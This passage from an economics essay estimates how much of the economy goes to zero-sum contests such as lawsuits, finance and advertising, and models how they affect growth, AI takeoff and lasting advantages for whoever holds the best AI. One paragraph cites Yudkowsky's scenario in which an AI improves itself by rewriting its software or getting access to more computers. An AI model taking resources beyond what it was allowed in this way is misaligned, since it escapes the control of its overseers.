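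The shares leave out some contests. About 82% of American workers are outside the 11 skilled professions, including security guards and many of the clerks who process disputed bills. The shares also leave out computers, office space and unpaid effort such as writing job applications. Counting what they omit would raise the lower rows, though probably not to a quarter.

The benefits of teaching, research and engineering add up to 24.6% of national income in the same estimates. That is much larger than the losses, but it doesn't make lawsuits any less wasteful. If two companies stopped paying lawyers to cancel each other out, the lawyers could do something useful and society would still have the teachers' work.

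### Whether the share has risen

Turner's argument also depends on people and money moving into contests as machines take over productive work. In his story, farmers become criminals and police. American workers also left farming. Half of them worked in farming, forestry and fishing in 1870, and less than 4% did in 1970, according to figures that Wallis and North collected. Of the 46 percentage points that farming lost, trade gained about 14, services and government between 9 and 10 each, manufacturing more than 8, and finance, insurance and property less than 5. These numbers are rough because the categories changed over the century, but most of the people who would once have farmed clearly did not go into contests.

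Over the same period, the transaction sector's share of GNP more than doubled. Wallis and North thought that part of the increase was work people had once done for themselves without pay. They attributed the rest to a more specialised economy, larger companies and a larger role for government. The private part of the sector rose only from 40.3% to 40.8% of GNP in the 20 years after 1950.

The trend also depends on which jobs count as transaction work. By Wallis and North's definition, transaction workers rose from 15% of the workforce in 1900 to 38% in 1970. Davis pointed out that farmers were also managers because they ran their own businesses, while some clerks arguably improve the product. Counting the farmers and leaving out the clerks makes the share fall from 32% to 22% instead.

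Changing categories also explain most of the apparent growth in persuasion. Antioch's update puts persuasion's share of employment at 29% in 2003 and 30% in 2009, up from 26% in 1993. Half of the increase by 2003 came from replacing "actors and directors" with a much broader category that includes artists and musicians, and another third came from a broader category of health workers. Antioch warns that only years with the same categories are really comparable. Teachers and health workers, whose work is mostly not a contest, accounted for about three-quarters of the rise between 2003 and 2009.

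Finance is the clearest case of growth. Lockwood and colleagues cite a study in which the share of American workers in one part of finance, similar to their own category, rose from 0.35% in 1980 to 0.87% in 2005. Pay there rose from 1.09 to 3.62 times the average elsewhere. By these figures, its share of all pay rose from about 0.4% to 3%. If each added dollar of pay cost other people 33 cents, the increase would cost them about 0.9% of national income. If it cost them the full dollar, they would lose about 2.7%.

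Talented people moved in the same direction. Among men who were at Harvard around 1970, more than twice as many went into academia as into finance. Among those who were there around 1990, 50% more went into finance than into academia.

Turner's figures for finance and business services continue to 2018, but they are harder to interpret. Business services include engineers and office cleaners as well as lawyers. If a manufacturer replaces its own accountants with an accounting firm, business services grow even though the work is the same.

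More recent research mostly covers rent-seeking, which is only part of zero-sum work. Melo and Neilson propose a new estimate based on the mix of industries in American metropolitan areas. *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs*, a review by del Rosal (2019), finds that the costs are hard to measure and that people spend far less than the full value of the prizes they compete for. According to *Rent Seeking* (2017), data are scarce partly because people deny that it took place. None of this work settles whether the zero-sum share of the whole economy has risen. Some occupations with a lot of contest work have clearly grown, most clearly finance, but nobody has separated the contests from the useful work well enough to show a general trend.

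### A range and its questions

The zero-sum share is between about 2% and 25% of national income, depending on what you measure. The low end is how much other people lose because of finance and law today, minus what they gain from the useful work in those professions. This estimate assumes that no other profession does net harm.

The high-end estimate measures the income of people whose work often involves deciding who gets what. It helps show where contests could expand if AI made them cheaper, but most of the work it covers also serves other purposes.

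A third question is how much effort opposing sides could drop together without anyone losing anything useful. A reasonable guess is 5% to 10%, in line with the 8% in the second row of the table. The guess depends mainly on how much of their time managers spend competing for budgets, promotions and customers, which nobody has measured. If they spent half of their time on this instead of a quarter, the total would rise from 8% to 11%. That increase is about three times law's contribution to the 8%.

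## What it means for growth and the speed of AI takeoff

For growth, the size of the zero-sum share matters less than whether it is rising. Let s be the share of an economy's resources (its workers, machines, energy and computing power) that people use in contests. The rest produces useful output, so

useful output = (1 − s) × productivity × resources

Productivity here means output per unit of resources used for production. Useful output is the product of productivity, resources and 1 − s, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. A constant s therefore lowers useful output without slowing its growth, as in the town where a fifth of the workers were lawyers.

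Now suppose s rises from 25% to 50% over 20 years. The productive share of the economy then falls by a third, from 75% to 50%, or about 2% a year. The table shows how fast useful output would grow in this case and some others.

| Growth of productivity and resources | s stays the same | s rises from 10% to 25% over 20 years | s rises from 25% to 50% over 20 years | s rises from 25% to 50% over 5 years |
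|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1.1% | 0% | −5.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.0% | 2.9% | −3.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 28.8% | 27.4% | 19.9% |

If the zero-sum share of the economy, s, rose from 25% to 50% over 20 years, it would cancel ordinary growth of 2% a year, but it would only reduce growth of 30% a year to 27.4%. Useful output would then double every 2.9 years instead of every 2.6. The same rise over five years would slow growth more while it lasted, but growth would recover as soon as s stopped rising.

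Contests can't hold back very fast growth for long, because s can't go above 100%. To keep useful output growing at 2% a year while productivity and resources grew at 30% a year, s would have to rise from 25% to 93% in 10 years and to more than 99% in 20.

The clearest historical increase, the growth of American finance between 1980 and 2005, was far slower. Even if all the added work was zero-sum, it reduced the growth of useful output by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

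Forecasters who ignore contests can also overestimate growth when s isn't changing. Suppose a forecaster adds up the time AI saves in every job and concludes that it will raise annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. If a tenth of the savings arise in contests, and the parties put the saved time back into those contests, the true figure is 1.35 points. If a quarter of the savings do, it is about 1.1.

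### What would make the share rise

The zero-sum share, s, is the value of all prizes as a share of income times the fraction of that value that contestants spend. If prizes are worth 20% of income and contestants spend half of their value, s is 10%. In a Tullock contest, cheaper effort doesn't change the fraction spent. So if prizes grow as fast as the economy, s stays at 10% however good AI becomes, much as advertising's share of GDP held steady for decades.

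AI could raise the fraction spent by reducing the role of luck or letting more people enter. But even if contestants spent the full value of the prizes, s would only reach 20% in this example. For contests to take up half of the economy, the prizes would normally have to be worth at least half of all income.

Prizes could become more important if people spend a larger share of their income on status as they get richer, or if AI moves income from wages to ownership. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and concludes that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. People can use lawsuits or lobbying to fight over who owns a data centre or a patent, which is harder to do with someone else's wages.

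Expecting fast growth could itself make people fight harder over assets. Suppose a building site with a good power connection earns $1 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. The site is worth $20 million if buyers expect its income to stay the same, and $50 million if they expect it to grow by 3% a year. Two companies that would together spend half the site's value fighting over it would then spend $25 million instead of $10 million, although the site doesn't yet earn any more. Interest rates would probably rise too, offsetting some of the increase.

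### What forecasters expect

The damage from a rising zero-sum share depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow, and forecasts of that growth differ. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade.

Official forecasts are near the bottom of this range. In December 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. It thinks wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't yet reorganised their work around it.

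Economists expect only moderate growth even if AI advances very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI experts and people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Their forecasts for American growth clustered around 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in most official and private forecasts. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. The survey ended in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect most of that year's progress in AI.

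At the optimistic end, the economist Anton Korinek has published scenarios in which growth reaches 18% a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, finds sustained growth of 10% to 20% plausible, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*.

The next table shows how far s would have to rise to cancel what AI adds in some of these forecasts. It assumes that s starts at 10%, that growth would be 2% without AI, and that AI's contribution lasts for 20 years.

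| Forecast | What AI adds to annual growth | Value of s after 20 years that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | About 0.07 points | 11% |
| OECD | 0.2 to 0.6 points | 13% to 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | 33% |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | 16 points | 95% |

Turner's argument is therefore strongest if AI has little effect on production. In the middle of the OECD's range, a rise in s from 10% to 17% would cancel AI's contribution. That is conceivable, though s would have to rise more than three times as fast as finance's share of pay did. In Korinek's fastest scenario, contests would have to make up almost the entire economy to cancel AI's contribution.

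Most economists who expect modest growth give reasons other than zero-sum work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, they mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of power plants and chips. Shenk traces the disagreement about growth to whether AI can do work that has no clear measure of success, how quickly institutions will let people use it, and whether it can automate innovation itself.

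### Slow growth without contests

The best-developed case for slow growth is about weak links, the steps in production that hold back all the others. Suppose half the human work in making a loaf of bread is done at a desk and half at the oven or in the delivery van, and neither kind of work can replace the other. If AI does all the desk work, each worker can produce twice as much bread. If machines do 90% of all the work, output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold.

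If a tenth of the town's workers were lawyers whose efforts cancelled out, the town would make 10% less bread at every stage, but output would still grow twofold, tenfold and a hundredfold.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American data to estimate how much weak links matter. They allow one task to replace another to some extent, but not easily. They find that automation has historically raised growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, almost none of the productivity growth in American private business since then would have happened.

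When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year. In one version, machines take over every task and income becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth later falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. These two versions look almost the same for the first 75 years, so decades of modest growth wouldn't rule out explosive growth later.

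These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did in each industry at various dates. Their forecast also assumes that future automation will resemble past automation, which may be wrong if AI can learn most desk jobs within a few years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

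Researchers could distinguish weak links from contests by looking at what people spend money on. With weak links, spending shifts towards work that AI can't yet do, such as building houses or caring for patients. With contests, people keep spending heavily on work that AI already does well, such as legal research, and get no better results overall. Court filings have grown recently while cases end much as before, which looks more like a contest.

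Amodei offers a broader explanation in *Machines of Loving Grace* based on the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much being smarter helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a very intelligent AI may likewise have to wait for the results of a slow experiment or for data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and some plans would be illegal, harmful to people or physically impossible.

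Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He thinks that many more talented researchers could speed up major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. He is less confident about economic growth, because it depends more on people and institutions.

Rivals could be added to Amodei's list of limits on the returns to intelligence. In a lawsuit, those returns are high for each client but close to zero for the two combined. Companies' spending on AI is therefore a poor guide to how much AI will raise growth.

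### Whether contests hold production back

A weak link limits everything else, but an economy can produce more bread without more legal argument. Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to keep expanding for output to grow without limit, unless each unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo lists energy, logistics and science as likely bottlenecks, and art, hospitality and judicial work as likely supplementary.

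In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power. Supplementary work doesn't slow this growth, even if people still do some of it.

The model leaves out contests because it assumes the economy uses its resources to produce as much as possible. In a real economy, two companies may spend more on a lawsuit whenever the prize gets bigger, even though production doesn't require it. But if contests always took a quarter of the computing power, the other three-quarters would still grow at the same rate as the total, so contests would make the economy poorer without becoming a bottleneck.

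Security is more worrying. Restrepo lists policing and national security as bottlenecks because sustained growth is hard to imagine without order. A bakery can't bake if criminals have shut down its computers. If attackers double their computing power, defenders may have to double theirs just to keep producing. Criminals have some reason to stop before their costs exceed what they can steal, but governments at war may spend far more than they could gain economically.

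A contest can also delay production, and s doesn't measure that delay. Suppose opponents of a new power station take its owner to court, and each side spends $5 million. If the case delays the station by two years and the station would produce $500 million of electricity a year, it delays $1 billion of output, a hundred times the legal costs. Cheaper legal work could make such cases more common. It could also help the owner prepare a better application, or help the opponents show that they are right and the station should go somewhere else.

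### AI can take off before the economy does

Even a large drag on useful output needn't slow AI's own progress. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes a general economic speedup from an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI again. The size of an explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, an AI can improve itself by rewriting its software or getting access to more existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. GDP might barely change before this happened.

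*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses a similar loop in an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that AI researchers run on, so that AI does C × A units of research work. Then

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research work speeds up progress, β measures how much harder each further improvement gets, and δ is a constant. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 41%, even with no new chips. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, every doubling lowers the growth rate by 29%. Lawyers and advertisers can affect this feedback loop only by changing how much computing power is left for research.

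Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strong the loop is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes AI software about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to their index of AI capability. One extra point therefore has to make AI research about 15% more productive to lead to another full point. They roughly estimate that it makes research 9% more productive, so each point leads to only about 0.6 of another, and the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration on its own. But they find that it is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

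Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at making AI more efficient but not at most economically valuable work. Economic effects already lag behind AI's abilities. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

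Contests widen this gap between AI's abilities and GDP but have less effect on when very fast growth begins. If s rose from 25% to 50% over 20 years, productivity and resources would have to grow by about 22.5% a year for useful output to grow by 20% a year, the rate that marks the end of Davidson's impact takeoff.

Demand from zero-sum contests may speed up AI progress. A law firm and a bakery that pay the same subscription bring an AI company the same revenue, even if opposing lawyers cancel out the law firm's work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that growing revenue at a single AI firm can pay for more chips and data, and so accelerate AI progress without much effect on the wider economy.

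Advertising is the largest example. Meta earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Its capital expenditures were $34.9 billion that quarter, and it expected to spend at least $135 billion over the year. Some of this pays for AI that places advertisements, and some for AI with wider uses. Advertising revenue didn't cover all of Meta's spending, and its free cash flow for the quarter was −$2.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Outside investors finance most of the spending at AI labs, so research would continue without advertising, though probably with less money.

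Contests such as trading, advertising and litigation also compete with AI research for chips. If chipmakers can't produce more this year, every chip a trading firm or advertiser buys is one an AI laboratory can't use, and prices rise for everyone. Over several years, this demand encourages chipmakers to build more factories. It could therefore slow AI research at first and speed it up later.

### When one side has better AI

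The growth arithmetic doesn't measure how winnings are divided. Suppose a country has an income of $100 billion, and two groups of companies compete for prizes worth $20 billion of it. At first, each group wins half. Then one group gets much better AI and wins 80%, as the bakery chain did when its legal work became four times as effective. Its winnings rise from $10 billion to $16 billion a year. The other group loses $6 billion a year, or 6% of national income, even if GDP doesn't change.

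A short lead in AI can have lasting effects if the prize lasts longer than the lead. A company that has the best AI for six months might win a 20-year mining licence. A political party with better AI might win an election and then change the voting rules. When their rivals get equally good AI, the company and the party lose their AI advantage in future contests, but the company keeps its licence and the new voting rules stay in place.

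Access to the best AI is already unequal. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Holding back a dangerous model protects people from customers who would misuse it, but it also means that only the company that built the model can use it, in contests or in useful work.

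*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, examines whether such a lead lasts. Sytsma models two economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI further. The leader can also reinvest its extra income in hardware. The follower catches up by copying the leader's technology. The leader gains a decisive economic advantage when the forces that widen the gap are stronger than those that close it.

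Suppose reinvestment and experience would widen a lead by 15% a year, while copying would shrink it by 20%. The lead then shrinks by 5% a year on net and halves in about 14 years. If the two rates are reversed, it doubles in about 14 years. Small differences in how quickly technology spreads can determine whether a follower catches up or falls further behind.

An intelligence explosion is one way to get a decisive advantage, but Sytsma finds that ordinary reinvestment can also be enough. In many of the simulations, though, the follower catches up. The model assumes that AI is reliable and can perfectly replace human workers, so the results show what could happen rather than how likely it is. The model also leaves out lawsuits and other contests over existing wealth. Winning those would give a leader more money to reinvest, even if its AI produced nothing new.

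Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. This strategy could matter a great deal even if AI added nothing to world output, because it could affect which countries have power over others. Other countries may respond by competing harder, which would make the race more expensive for everyone.

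Growth statistics would be a poor warning of such a shift, because GDP can stay flat while one country or company wins a growing share of contracts, profits and court cases. Sytsma finds that a follower can do much more to prevent a lasting disadvantage if it acts while the gap is still small. Sytsma suggests watching how quickly each side adopts AI, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use.
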